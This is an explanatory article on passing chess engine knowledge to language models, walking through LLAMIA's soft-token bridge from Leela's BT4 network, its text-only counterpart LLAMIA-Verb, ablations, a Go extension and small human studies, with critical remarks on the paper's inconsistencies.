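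Kim and colleagues evaluated the comments with human judges and with an automatic evaluator they built, a GPT model that receives expert chess information and grades a comment's content and language. They report that the concept-guided comments were accurate, informative and fluent by both measures. The human ratings deserve more weight, since a GPT model may favour the style of another GPT model's comments.

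A good rating doesn't show that a concept has passed from Leela to GPT-4o. GPT-4o learned in its own training what chess writers mean by "threats", and it also receives the position and the move. The concept's name indicates which part of its existing knowledge to apply. The system also comments only on moves it is given, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out, so the ratings don't show whether the concepts would help a language model find a good move.

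Language models have become much better at chess since then. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6-Sol plays at 2071 Elo and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201, on the scale of the chess site Lichess. A model this strong can find many threats without a hint, and it can make better use of a vague hint.

### One fork as a label, a sentence and a vector

Suppose Black has a knight on b4, and White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1. Nothing guards the empty square c2. If the knight jumps there, it attacks the king and the rook at once. White has to get out of check, and Black then takes the rook.

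White also has a threat. The queen on f3 can take the pawn on f7, next to Black's king on e8. A bishop on c4 would protect the queen there, and Black's own pieces block the king's escape, so the capture is checkmate.

If it is White's turn, White gives mate before Black can fork. If it is Black's turn, Black forks with check, so White has to respond. But Black then has to stop White's mate on f7 before taking the rook.

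A bridge could pass on Black's threat as a label, as a sentence or as a vector.

| | "Threats: high" | "Black threatens Nc2+, forking king and rook" | Vector computed from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Missing | c2 is given; e1 and a1 can be found on the board | May be present |
| Urgency | Missing | The plus sign means check, but the side to move is missing | May be present |
| White's threat of mate | Missing | Missing | May be present |

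The label does not show which side is making the threat. It might also be missing, because threats by both sides can cancel out in Stockfish's "threats" term. Another possible reason is that many of the features this term counts concern pieces already under attack, and Black's knight isn't attacking the king or the rook yet.

A label such as "threats: high" is more useful to a language model that reads the board well. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, Bhaskar and colleagues found that Gemini-3.1-Pro chose an acceptable first move 82.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for C1-4B, a small language model trained for chess. Gemini could probably find a fork if the label prompted it to look, but C1-4B would often find nothing or describe a threat that doesn't exist. Hewitt and colleagues' experiments with invented words also support using the longer form instead of a short label.

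The sentence takes perhaps 15 tokens and leaves much less to work out. Its main omission can be fixed with about 20 more, by adding "White threatens mate on f7, so Black cannot safely take the rook yet." For this position, then, everything a player needs can be said in ordinary language in about 35 tokens.

Describing these interactions gets harder as the number of threats grows. Ten threats form 45 pairs, and any pair might interact as the fork and the mate do. A program that described every pair would fill the prompt with trivial statements, so it has to work out which threats matter. The engine's principal variation can help. If its best line for Black starts by defending f7, the program can infer that the mate threat takes priority over winning the rook.

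The main limitation of any such summary is that the language model cannot recover a fact that the program left out. Harini and colleagues argue that the summary is also fixed before the language model begins to reason, whereas attention can pick out different aspects of a vector at each step. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because attention can also pick out different parts of a long text.

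A vector can also leave things out. LLAMIA's 32 soft tokens amount to 81,920 numbers when the language model is Qwen3-4B, but the bridge computes them from only 1,024 activations. Those activations may well encode the fork, since Leela represents the destination squares of future moves and BT4 has features for mate threats. The bridge could still lose it, which a probe on the soft tokens could test. Removing the black knight and checking whether the vector changes would show little, because the vector changes whenever the position does.

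Harini and colleagues got better results from vectors than from text on all six chess tasks. Their text contained moves, probabilities and evaluations but no named concepts, so it was closer to Lee and colleagues' tags than to a sentence about a fork. Better wording alone achieved little in their tests. When GPT-5 rewrote comments made by putting engine numbers into a fixed template, the score rose only from 0.31 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

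### Checking the message, and the limits of the list

A person can check the sentence about the fork in a few seconds by placing a knight on c2 and looking at what it attacks. A program can run the same check on millions of positions. The label "threats: high" is vaguer, but anyone can compare it with Stockfish's score. A person can't judge a soft token without first interpreting it with a probe or another language model.

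Errors are also easier to trace with readable messages than with vectors. If the prompt correctly describes the fork but the comment describes a different threat, the language model made the mistake. If the prompt was already wrong, the error came from the probe or the ranking. This check makes it easy to diagnose Lee and colleagues' example, which has a correct verdict but a false reason.

The drawback is that the system can pass on only the concepts on its list. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their list lacks "fork" and "pin", which are among the first tactical terms a chess student learns. For the knight on b4, the closest concept on the list is "threats".

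A programmer could add forks quite easily by writing a rule that finds them, using it to label a large set of positions, and fitting a new direction. Bhaskar and colleagues' template program already runs separate checks for tactical patterns. Concepts that depend on judgement take more work because strong players have to label the positions by hand, as experts did for Lomasov and colleagues' Chess960 test. If Leela relies on a pattern that no player has noticed, nobody can label examples of it, so the prompt can't include it.

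## Chess engine activations as extra tokens: LLAMIA

In September 2026, Harini and colleagues presented LLAMIA (Large Language and Action Models with Internal Agents). It passes a chess network's activations themselves to a language model, so it does not need a list of named concepts. The activations come from BT4, which is listed first among the strongest available networks in Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* and stays frozen throughout. The language model is Qwen3, in versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (trained weights).

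### One question, two looks at the board

In the earlier position with the black knight on b4, Black can fork White's king and rook by moving the knight to c2, but White threatens mate on f7. Suppose it is Black's turn and a user asks LLAMIA whether Black can win the rook. The prompt contains the position in standard text notation.

The language model can write six commands, which display the board, make a move, take one back, set up a new position, start a search by Leela, or get BT4's immediate assessment of the position. When the model writes the last of these, get_policy, a program interrupts it and runs the position through BT4.

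The program then adds about 150 tokens of text to the model's context, listing moves with their probabilities and value estimates. It also adds 32 soft tokens that the bridge computes from BT4's activations. The model can attend to both as it continues writing.

The text might list the fork first, with a probability of 0.55 (an invented number). The model can check this by playing out the line, in which the knight moves to c2, White's king moves to d1, and the knight takes the rook on a1. When the model queries BT4 again, BT4 processes a position in which White can give mate at once, and the model receives a second set of soft tokens alongside the first. It can then take the moves back and answer that Black has to defend f7 before taking the rook.

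LLAMIA does behave like this on some tasks. Harini and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 500 episodes per task by how the model used the engine. In game commentary, the most common pattern (40%) was to play a hypothetical move, query the engine again and compare the results. In predicting human moves, the most common pattern (48%) was to consult the engine and then choose a different move. No training reward targets either pattern, and the prompt only tells the model to use get_policy sparingly. The 14-billion-parameter version consults the engine 1.9 times per question on average.

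The paper contradicts itself on when the soft tokens are inserted. In the main description, they come with every get_policy call, so the language model decides when to get them. In one appendix, the program inserts them whenever a move changes the board, and get_policy returns only text. The model would then get new soft tokens each time it plays or takes back a move, whether or not it has called get_policy.

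### From 1,024 numbers to 163,840

The calculation behind each set of soft tokens is short:

```
z = H(G(s))
```

Here s is the position on the board, G is BT4 up to its fourteenth layer, and G(s) is a list of 1,024 activations. H is the bridge. The result, z, is 32 soft tokens, each the same length as one of the language model's embeddings. With Qwen3-14B, z has 32 × 5,120, or 163,840, numbers.

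The toy bridge described earlier was a single matrix, but LLAMIA's bridge uses three in sequence. Between them, it applies a function called GeLU to each number, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. This step keeps the three matrices from being equivalent to one and lets the bridge respond to combinations of activations, such as those indicating that a piece is both attacked and undefended.

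Expanding the 1,024 activations into 163,840 numbers adds no information about the position, because two positions with the same activations would also get the same soft tokens. Similarly, the toy bridge turned four activations into six numbers, but the third number was always twice the third activation, and the fifth was always three times the second activation. The extra size helps the language model because it can attend to each of the 32 soft tokens separately.

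Information is more likely to be lost before the bridge. BT4 has a separate list of 1,024 activations for each of the 64 squares, but Harini and colleagues treat G(s) as a single list and don't explain how they get it from the 64. They may have averaged the lists, used the list for one square, or trained a layer to combine them.

If the bridge averages the activations over the board, the language model may not learn which piece is threatened. Suppose one of the 1,024 activations is 1 on the threatened piece's square and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 1/64 wherever that piece stands, so the bridge could convey only that some piece is threatened.

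Averaging would probably lose less of the information in BT4's real activations than it does here. According to Lc0, BT4 gives every square information about the whole board at the start, and some squares in the later layers may store information about the whole position. One square's list can therefore describe much more than that square.

Leela's own output heads avoid this risk. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), which Harini and colleagues cite for BT4, describes heads that keep the squares separate. The policy head compares the starting square's list with the destination square's. Even the value head, which only evaluates the position as a whole, takes 32 numbers from each square and joins all 2,048 in a fixed order.

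### Training the bridge, then both together

In the first stage, Harini and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the bridge, using 5 million positions. They give the source as Leela's games against itself in the main text, but as a Lichess database in the appendices, where they describe selecting games between players rated at least 1200. They ran each position through BT4 once, without search, to get the activations and the preferred move.

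The main text describes one kind of training question, in which the language model is given the soft tokens and has to name the top move. A bridge trained only on this could learn to convey only the move. But the appendix describes four kinds of question, which ask for an evaluation, the principal variation, up to ten legal moves, or a brief description of the position. One sample description mentions "threats from Black's Knight and Pawn". The bridge therefore gets at least some direct training in conveying threats, although Harini and colleagues do not say who or what wrote the descriptions.

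In the sample prompts for this stage, the soft tokens are the only description of the board, so the language model must infer the pieces' positions from them to list legal moves. The paper does not report the share of correct answers, which would be a good measure of how much information about the board remains after the reduction to 1,024 numbers.

The second stage unfreezes the language model and trains it together with the bridge by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying the correct text. The method, DAPO, has the model attempt each question eight times. Suppose two attempts earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two good attempts a score of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens the model wrote in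 the good attempts more likely and those in the others less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change.

Training does not score the soft tokens, because the model does not write them. But it still backpropagates through them to the bridge, so the bridge can learn to pass on whatever helps with the tasks. This stage used about 850,000 examples. When Harini and colleagues skipped the first stage, the second was unstable for its first 40%.

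The second stage also changes the language model, so some of the improvement could come from chess the model itself has learned. To check this, Harini and colleagues trained several control systems, including one that gets the engine's output only as text.

Outsiders cannot train the weights of closed models such as GPT-5.1, so they cannot add a bridge of this kind. Harini and colleagues suggest that LLAMIA could instead answer a closed model's questions in ordinary language. LLAMIA would then have to put the engine's knowledge into words, although it could tailor them to the question.

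### Six tasks

Harini and colleagues wanted tasks that neither the engine nor the language model could do well alone.

| Task | Measure | Score of the 14-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the move of a player rated 1100 to 1900 | Share of moves matched | 53% |
| Do the same for grandmasters, players short of time and mismatched opponents | Share of moves matched | 49% or 57% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.71 or 0.67 |
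| Rank puzzles by how interesting players find them | Rank correlation | 0.52 |
| Explain the reason for a move | Word overlap with a human's comment, from 0 to 100 | 45.8 or 50.3 |
| Comment on a whole game | Grade from GPT-4o, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 |

Three tasks have two scores because the paper's summary and its detailed results disagree. The summary's figure comes first.

For the first two tasks, the best move is often the wrong answer, because a player rated 1100 frequently misses it. Harini and colleagues first tried rewarding only exact matches, but these were so rare that training collapsed. They settled on a reward of 1, 0.5 or 0.25 when the target move comes first, second or third in a ranking, and 0 otherwise. The training data pair 500,000 positions with the moves that people played, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark elsewhere that LLAMIA gets no supervision from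 human moves.

LLAMIA does well here for a model trained on only 20,000 games. The best specialist, a network called Allie that imitates human players, trained on 93 million games and matched 55% of moves on the first task. On the second task Allie matched 45%, less than either of LLAMIA's figures.

The puzzle tasks use data from Lichess, which treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle. Every puzzle therefore has a rating, which serves as its difficulty. Players also vote on whether they like a puzzle, and the votes serve as a measure of how interesting it is. A rank correlation of 1 means that LLAMIA ranks the puzzles in the same order as the players' data, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

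For the last task, Harini and colleagues collected 1,900 games with spoken commentary, about 500 hours, from chess commentator Agadmator's YouTube channel. They transcribed the videos and matched each passage to the moves it discusses. GPT-4o graded LLAMIA's commentary using the human transcript and Leela's best lines as references. GPT-4o's grades were also part of the training reward for this task, so the score of 0.75 partly measures how well LLAMIA learned to write commentary that GPT-4o grades highly.

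None of the six tasks directly tests whether LLAMIA recognizes a threat. A system could match many human moves, or rank puzzles fairly well, using signals that only correlate with threats. The two writing tasks come closest, but a single score for a whole comment does not show whether the threat the comment describes is real. A direct test would be easy to build, since a program can list the threats in any position and compare them with LLAMIA's answer.

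### How many soft tokens, and from which layer

Harini and colleagues retrained the 14-billion-parameter version with different numbers of soft tokens. The average covers the benchmark tasks, and the last column shows the total number of tokens in a typical episode.

| Soft tokens per set | Average score | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.1 | 680 |
| 8 | 49.7 | 720 |
| 16 | 54.9 | 790 |
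| 32 | 56.9 | 920 |
| 64 | 56.7 | 1,180 |

Harini and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra bandwidth that more soft tokens give the bridge, but it is more likely that the language model finds the information easier to use when it is spread out. Four soft tokens already contain 20,480 numbers, twenty times as many as the bridge receives, and in principle even one could hold all 1,024 activations. Attention retrieves information token by token, so a bridge with 32 soft tokens could put the state of the king's defences in one and an attacked knight in another. Harini and colleagues did not test whether individual soft tokens specialize in this way. A bridge that produces more soft tokens also has more weights to train, which may contribute to the rise.

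A set of 32 extra tokens takes up little of the context, about as much as the 35-token description of the fork and the mate threat in the earlier example.

The choice of layer made less difference. Harini and colleagues took the activations from layer 14 because the bridge made the smallest errors there in the first training stage. They also trained simple probes on every layer of BT4. The results for some of the layers are:

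| What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Output heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The move a person played | 2% | 8% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| The same side's best next move | 10% | 47% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| Puzzle difficulty (rank correlation) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Whether a tactical motif is present | 50% | 63% | 72% | 71% | 66% |

The differences between layers 12, 13 and 14 are within the noise. The second row closely matches Jenner and colleagues' probe result for an older Leela network.

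Tactical motifs are about as easy to detect in layer 14 as anywhere else in BT4. This is some evidence against the concern that a bridge connected to one late layer would miss reasons that are readable only in earlier layers. But tactical motifs are one broad category, and 71% accuracy is not high. Probes for more specific concepts, such as control of the centre, might show a different pattern.

The figures in the first row are strangely low. A probe on BT4's output heads matches only 13% of human moves, while Stockfish's top choice matches 39% in the same paper. BT4 is also a very strong player, so its top choice should match about as often. Probably either the probes are weak or information about squares is lost before the activations reach them. If information is lost, the bridge may be missing it too.

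To support their choice of layer, Harini and colleagues also cite the features that Lin and colleagues found in layer 14 of BT4. But Lin and colleagues count layers from 0, so their layer 14 is the fifteenth and last. Harini and colleagues appear to count from 1 and to use the fourteenth. The mismatch probably matters little, because the late layers are so similar.

### Does a stronger engine help?

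If the bridge passes on chess knowledge, a stronger source network should produce better results. Harini and colleagues replaced BT4 with weaker Leela networks and retrained the bridge and the language model each time.

| Network | Activations per square | Elo without search | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T72 | 256 | 2010 | 38.7 |
| T80 | 768 | 2250 | 46.3 |
| T82 | 768 | 2292 | 48.9 |
| BT3 | 768 | 2510 | 51.7 |
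| BT4 | 1,024 | 2810 | 56.9 |

The scores rise steadily with playing strength, but the networks differ in other ways too. T72 is a convolutional network like AlphaZero's, which mixes information only between neighbouring squares at each step. The other four are transformers, which use attention across the whole board. The stronger networks also tend to have more activations per square, so the bridge may simply be getting more information.

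The three networks in the middle give the best comparison because they all have 768 activations per square. Among these, the average still rises from 46.3 to 51.7, so playing strength, or something closely connected with it, seems to matter. But the improvement may not come through the soft tokens, because LLAMIA also receives the engine's moves and evaluations as text, and a stronger engine makes these more accurate.

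In a related experiment, moving from a 4-billion-parameter language model to a 14-billion-parameter one improved scores 2.4 to 3.1 times as much with transformer engines as with convolutional ones. For example, the score for ranking puzzles by interest rose from 40 to 46 with T78, a convolutional network, and from 41 to 55 with T80, a transformer. The larger language model could apparently use information in T80's activations that the smaller one could not.

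Harini and colleagues name three confounds that prevent them from attributing the result to the engines' architecture. A language model is itself a transformer, so its attention may be better suited to activations from another transformer. The transformer engines in their set are also larger than the others. Finally, the bridge's design may work better with transformers.

The second of these may not apply. Harini and colleagues give T78 95 million parameters and BT4 240 million, but Lc0's own figures make the convolutional T78 slightly larger than BT4, the strongest transformer, at 194.5 million parameters to 191.3 million.

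### The same soft tokens at two skill levels

When LLAMIA predicts a human move, the prompt includes the player's rating. Harini and colleagues compared the language model's attention with ratings of 1100 and 2000 in the prompt, keeping the soft tokens the same. They used one position with a back-rank mate, in which a rook or queen checkmates a king trapped on the edge of the board behind its own pawns. Attention concentrated on the squares and pieces involved in the mate when the rating was 2000, but spread out towards the pieces on the board more generally when it was 1100.

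This fits the paper's argument that the language model can use different information from the same vectors depending on the task. One would expect a strong player to see the mate and a weak player to count the pieces. If the effect is real, it would be useful for teaching, since explanations for beginners and experts could draw on different information.

Harini and colleagues present a picture of attention on the board, but the language model attends to soft tokens, not squares. Each of the 32 soft tokens depends on all 1,024 activations, so none corresponds to a particular square. They do not explain how they assigned the attention to squares. A high attention weight also shows only that the model retrieved something, which may not have affected its answer.

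An experiment like those on Leela's activations would give stronger evidence. It would replace the soft tokens with those from a nearly identical position without the mate and measure how the predicted moves change. If LLAMIA uses the information about the mate mainly when imitating strong players, its predictions should change much more at a rating of 2000 than at 1100.

### The same method in Go

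Harini and colleagues also connected Qwen3 to KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine. The task was again to predict a person's move, this time for players at two amateur ranks, 5 kyu (intermediate) and 5 dan (strong). They used the same two training stages, with 8,000 training positions for the task.

The 14-billion-parameter version with soft tokens matched 48% of moves at 5 kyu and 50% at 5 dan. A version that received KataGo's top moves as text matched 36% and 39%. KataGo-HumanSL, a network built to imitate players of a given rank, matched 46% and 50%. The soft-token version beat the text version by 8 to 12 percentage points at all three model sizes, and the 8-billion soft-token version (43% and 46%) beat the 14-billion text version.

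The consistent lead makes it unlikely that the chess results depend on something peculiar to Leela. But predicting moves is a narrow test that does not show whether the language model could explain a move or recognize that a group of stones is in atari.

The Go version also makes the missing step in chess more puzzling. KataGo keeps 384 activations for each of the board's 361 intersections. Harini and colleagues treat the intersections as separate tokens and set the bridge's input width to 384, so the bridge apparently receives a separate list of activations for each intersection and can preserve information about location. They say the bridge is the same as in chess except for its input width. But if the chess bridge turned the list for each of the 64 squares into 32 soft tokens, a single position would produce 2,048 soft tokens.

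## The same engine passed as text and as vectors

LLAMIA's language model might have scored just as well with a written report from the same engine instead of soft tokens. To find out, Harini and colleagues trained a second system, LLAMIA-Verb, which gets BT4's output only as text. They call the gap between the two systems the verbalization debt, meaning the performance lost when a language model gets a source network's knowledge as text instead of vectors.

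### The matched pair

Both systems start from the same Qwen3 model, query the same frozen BT4 network, and use the same commands and prompts. They train on the same tasks with the same rewards. Each query returns about 150 tokens of text with the engine's top moves, scores and principal variations. LLAMIA also gets 32 soft tokens, so the comparison is between text alone and text plus vectors.

The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter versions. The last column shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was given similar engine text and five worked examples but no training on the tasks.

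| Task | LLAMIA-Verb | LLAMIA | GPT-5.1 with engine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the move of a player rated 1100 to 1900 | 45% | 53% | 45% |
| Do the same for grandmasters, players short of time and mismatched opponents | 39% | 49% or 57% | 40% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | 0.45 | 0.71 or 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Rank puzzles by interest | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Explain the reason for a move | 33.2 | 45.8 or 50.3 | 37.5 |
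| Comment on a whole game | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

LLAMIA leads on every task, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the size of its lead. The lead is either 10 or 18 percentage points on the second task, 0.26 or 0.22 on difficulty, and about 13 or 17 points on explaining moves.

The two systems perform almost equally when the answer is just the best line of play. LLAMIA solved 91.5% of the puzzles and LLAMIA-Verb 88.5%. They differ most in ranking puzzles by how interesting they are, where LLAMIA-Verb's ranking is almost uncorrelated with the players' votes.

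LLAMIA and LLAMIA-Verb differ in training as well as interface, although Harini and colleagues describe the interface as the only difference. LLAMIA-Verb has no bridge, so it skipped the first training stage, which used 5 million positions. Some of LLAMIA's lead may come from that extra training. Training LLAMIA-Verb on written versions of the same examples would have shown how much.

### Larger language models and longer training

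A larger language model might get more out of the same text. The two tasks with the largest debts give a mixed answer.

| | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary, LLAMIA-Verb | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Commentary, LLAMIA | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Puzzle interest, LLAMIA-Verb | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Puzzle interest, LLAMIA | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

LLAMIA-Verb improves with size, but even the largest LLAMIA-Verb scores lower than the smallest LLAMIA on all six tasks. Harini and colleagues conclude that scaling up the language model does not close the gap within the range of sizes they tested.

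Their other results suggest that a wider range might have changed the finding for commentary. Given engine text, Qwen3-14B without task training scored 0.15. The larger Qwen3-235B, also without task training, scored 0.46 on a sample of 100 positions, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.55. Both larger models beat LLAMIA-Verb, even though only LLAMIA-Verb had been trained on the task.

Larger models' greater chess knowledge and better writing explain only part of their success. The engine's text more than doubled GPT-5.1's commentary score, which was 0.23 without the engine. The text evidently contains useful information that LLAMIA-Verb failed to use. LLAMIA still scored 0.20 higher than GPT-5.1, but GPT-4o graded this task, and LLAMIA had been trained on GPT-4o's grades.

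For puzzle interest, using a stronger language model made no difference. GPT-5.1 scored 0.12 without the engine and 0.10 with it, a difference within the margin of error.

Harini and colleagues also trained versions of both systems on example answers alone, without reinforcement learning. For puzzle interest, these versions already showed almost the whole debt, with LLAMIA scoring 0.48 and LLAMIA-Verb 0.07. Reinforcement learning raised those scores by 0.04 and 0.01. For commentary, it raised them by 0.17 and 0.08, which widened the debt from 0.26 to 0.35. Reinforcement learning therefore helped LLAMIA most on commentary, a long writing task in which it can query the engine about several positions before it answers.

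### Different habits

The two systems also learned to use the engine differently. When GPT-4o sorted episodes into five patterns of engine use, LLAMIA's most common pattern changed with the task, but LLAMIA-Verb followed the engine's recommendation in most episodes (62% to 76%) on every task.

Harini and colleagues measured the variety of these patterns with entropy, which is 0 if a system always shows the same pattern and 1.61 if all five patterns are equally common. For the first 30% of training, both systems were at about 0.75. LLAMIA then rose to 1.53, while LLAMIA-Verb levelled off at 0.93.

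Following the engine is a poor way to predict a weak player's moves. The category's meaning is also unclear when the task is to rate how interesting a puzzle is, since a recommended move isn't a rating.

According to Harini and colleagues, LLAMIA-Verb settled on one habit because the text gives the same kind of summary however the model queries the engine. This explanation is unconvincing because the text changes with the position. If LLAMIA-Verb played out the knight fork from the earlier example and queried BT4 again, the new text would list White's mating move first, so a written report is enough for this kind of exploration.

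Comparing two lists of numbers may have been harder for LLAMIA-Verb than comparing two sets of soft tokens was for LLAMIA. Training may also have reinforced a habit that LLAMIA-Verb developed early. The published error margins cover the choice of test positions but not the variation between training runs, so the habits could be partly due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the scores, because LLAMIA leads at all three model sizes.

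With vectors, LLAMIA answers a question in 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.2 for LLAMIA-Verb. Each LLAMIA query adds more tokens to the context (182, compared with 150), but LLAMIA makes fewer queries per question (1.9, compared with 2.9). It therefore takes in 346 tokens from the engine per question, compared with 435 for LLAMIA-Verb.

### What the controls rule out

Unlike an ordinary language model, LLAMIA has practised chess tasks and has 32 extra vectors in its input, which come from a strong engine. Harini and colleagues trained further versions of the 14-billion-parameter model to separate the effects of the practice, the extra vectors and the engine.

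| Version | Human moves (1100 to 1900) | Difficulty | Interest | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 34% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Soft tokens from ChessCLIP | 39% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Engine text only (LLAMIA-Verb) | 45% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| LLAMIA with 8 of 32 soft tokens shuffled | 50% | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Soft tokens without engine text | 53% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| LLAMIA | 53% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

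The version without an engine got the same reinforcement learning and did worst on all four tasks, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain LLAMIA's results.

The ChessCLIP network encodes a chess board as vectors but does not work out good moves. Its vectors filled the same 32 places in the input, apparently without any engine text. They helped with commentary but made almost no difference to the puzzle tasks. Neither extra room in the input nor a different encoding of the board is therefore enough for the puzzles. LLAMIA needs something that BT4 computes, although this control does not identify what.

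The version with soft tokens and no engine text did almost as well as the full system, so the soft tokens can evidently supply nearly everything LLAMIA gets from BT4. The earlier experiment with weaker engines left this unclear because a better engine improved both the soft tokens and the text. Harini and colleagues kept the text because the language model occasionally lost track of the board without it.

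The shuffled version replaced some of the soft tokens during training with those from other, random chess positions. The model still received 32 vectors, but some described the wrong board. The score for interest fell from 0.52 to 0.46 with 4 tokens shuffled, and to 0.38 with 8.

Harini and colleagues describe this as a collapse towards LLAMIA-Verb, which is too strong, because LLAMIA keeps about two-thirds of its lead with 8 soft tokens shuffled. They also report that the damage is fastest for interest and slowest for predicting moves, but the share of the lead lost is similar on all four tasks, between 31% and 38%.

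Losing a quarter of the soft tokens thus removes about a third of the benefit. If every soft token contained the same information, the remaining 24 should have been enough. Either different soft tokens contain different information, or the wrong ones mislead the language model. Shuffling all 32 would have been a cleaner test, but the experiment shuffled at most 8.

A fixed template was used to test whether awkward wording was lowering the text version's score. A program filled in its three lines with the quality of the move, the engine's preferred line and the best alternative, and GPT-5 then rewrote them. Rewriting raised the commentary score only slightly, to 0.39, which is almost exactly LLAMIA-Verb's score. Rewriting adds no facts, so the test rules out only bad style as the problem. A GPT model that could query the engine about any position scored 0.55.

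### Twelve chess players

Harini and colleagues recruited 14 players from university chess clubs, all rated at least 1700. For screening, the players watched 20 short clips and tried to spot the computer player. The 12 who got at least 14 right took part in two studies.

In one study, each player watched ten clips, each showing five moves by each side, and picked out the computer. They identified LLAMIA in 39% of trials and LLAMIA-Verb in 72%. Players who recognized LLAMIA-Verb often said that its moves were too consistent.

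Twelve players judged ten clips each, for a total of 120 judgments. If a third of these concerned LLAMIA, any result from about 35% to 65% would be consistent with guessing. The players probably could not tell LLAMIA from a person, but its 39% is not good evidence that it seemed more human than a person did. The result for LLAMIA-Verb is well outside the range expected from guessing.

Harini and colleagues attribute LLAMIA's human-like play to the vectors alone, although its training also rewarded it for matching human moves. LLAMIA-Verb had the same training, so training alone does not explain the difference between the two systems.

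In the other study, all 12 players compared the two systems' comments on 15 positions, for a total of 180 judgments. They preferred LLAMIA's comment in 72% of cases and LLAMIA-Verb's in 18%, and had no preference in 10%. They also rated the comments from 1 to 5.

| | LLAMIA | LLAMIA-Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Insight | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The larger difference is in insight. Harini and colleagues take this as a sign that text preserves what is happening on the board but loses the reasons. They also call the two systems' accuracy comparable, but the accuracy scores differ by 1.1 points on a five-point scale, so LLAMIA-Verb's comments were apparently less correct as well as less insightful. The 180 judgments cover only 15 pairs of comments, so a few unusually good or bad comments could have shifted the averages.

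After reading each comment, the players also estimated which side was winning, on a scale from −3 to 3. Harini and colleagues compared these estimates with Stockfish's evaluations. In simple positions, the correlation was 0.82 after LLAMIA's comments and 0.79 after LLAMIA-Verb's. In complex positions, it was 0.69 after LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 after LLAMIA-Verb's, and 0.15 for players who read no comment.

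Harini and colleagues consider this their clearest human evidence that text loses information in complex positions. However, each group contained only five positions, so a change in one could greatly alter the correlation.

A bigger problem is that the players had to estimate the evaluation, which is one of the few things the engine text contains. LLAMIA-Verb could have shown its readers who was winning by repeating a number from its prompt. Its readers' poor estimates therefore suggest that it failed to use or mention the evaluation, not that the text had lost it.

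### How much text would it take?

LLAMIA's written comments gave readers a good idea of who was winning and why, so words can convey at least that much of what LLAMIA got from BT4. Words may still be too limited to give the language model what it needs from the engine, which might be much more.

The usual argument for this compares capacities. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), which Harini and colleagues cite when they introduce the verbalization debt, puts a text token at about 15 bits. A vector of 2,560 numbers with 16 bits each has 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which replaces the text output of software tools with vectors, gives a more careful version:

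```
text:         tokens x log2(size of the vocabulary)
soft tokens:  tokens x usable numbers per token x log2(values per number)
```

"Values per number" means how many values of each number the language model can tell apart. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each text token carries 15 bits. If only 100 of a soft token's numbers are usable, and the model can distinguish four values of each, the soft token carries 200 bits. That is far below 40,960 bits but about 13 times as much as a text token carries. The formula also assumes that every combination of values can occur.

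Capacity is only an upper limit, and a chess position needs little of it. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so the whole board takes fewer than 240 bits, or 16 text tokens under perfect coding. The position and the moves just before it fully determine BT4's activations, and both systems already have the position in their prompts. The language model could therefore, in principle, work out almost everything the soft tokens convey about the board. The soft tokens save it that calculation, because BT4 has already done it.

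Replacing words with vectors does not always help, even inside a single language model. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes Coconut, a version of the small model GPT-2 that feeds its own vectors back into its input instead of writing out its reasoning. On a test with many options to choose from, Coconut was 97% accurate, against 77.5% for a version that reasoned in words. On elementary maths problems it was worse, at 34% against 43%, although the vectors had far more capacity than words on both tests.

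Harini and colleagues name three of BT4's results that the text leaves out: the probabilities of all the legal moves, the values of the resulting positions, and features such as king safety. It would help to know how many tokens adding them would take.

According to Lc0, its policy head distinguishes 1,862 possible moves. A typical middlegame position has only about 35 legal moves, so the full probability distribution is easy to write down as a list of about 35 numbers.

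The values take more computing because BT4's value head rates only the position it is given. To get a value for each move, the program has to make the move and run the network again. Leela can print such figures for every move. In the forum thread *Python Chess and TSCP*, Ferdy (2019) recommends the VerboseMoveStats setting to a programmer who wants both the probabilities and the values.

An entry in the style of the paper's example, "Nc2: P=0.34, +0.12;", takes about 17 tokens if each digit counts as one. A terser entry, "Nc2 34 12", takes about 10. By this rough estimate, the full table for 35 moves would take 350 to 600 tokens, or two to four times the 150 that LLAMIA-Verb gets now. At 2.9 queries per question, the tables would total at most about 1,700 tokens, or 5% of the 32,768 that the model can take in.

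Such a table would even have an advantage over LLAMIA's soft tokens in giving the values of the moves. The soft tokens come from a single run of BT4 on the current position, so they can contain at most a prediction of how BT4 would rate the positions that follow, while the table would contain the actual ratings.

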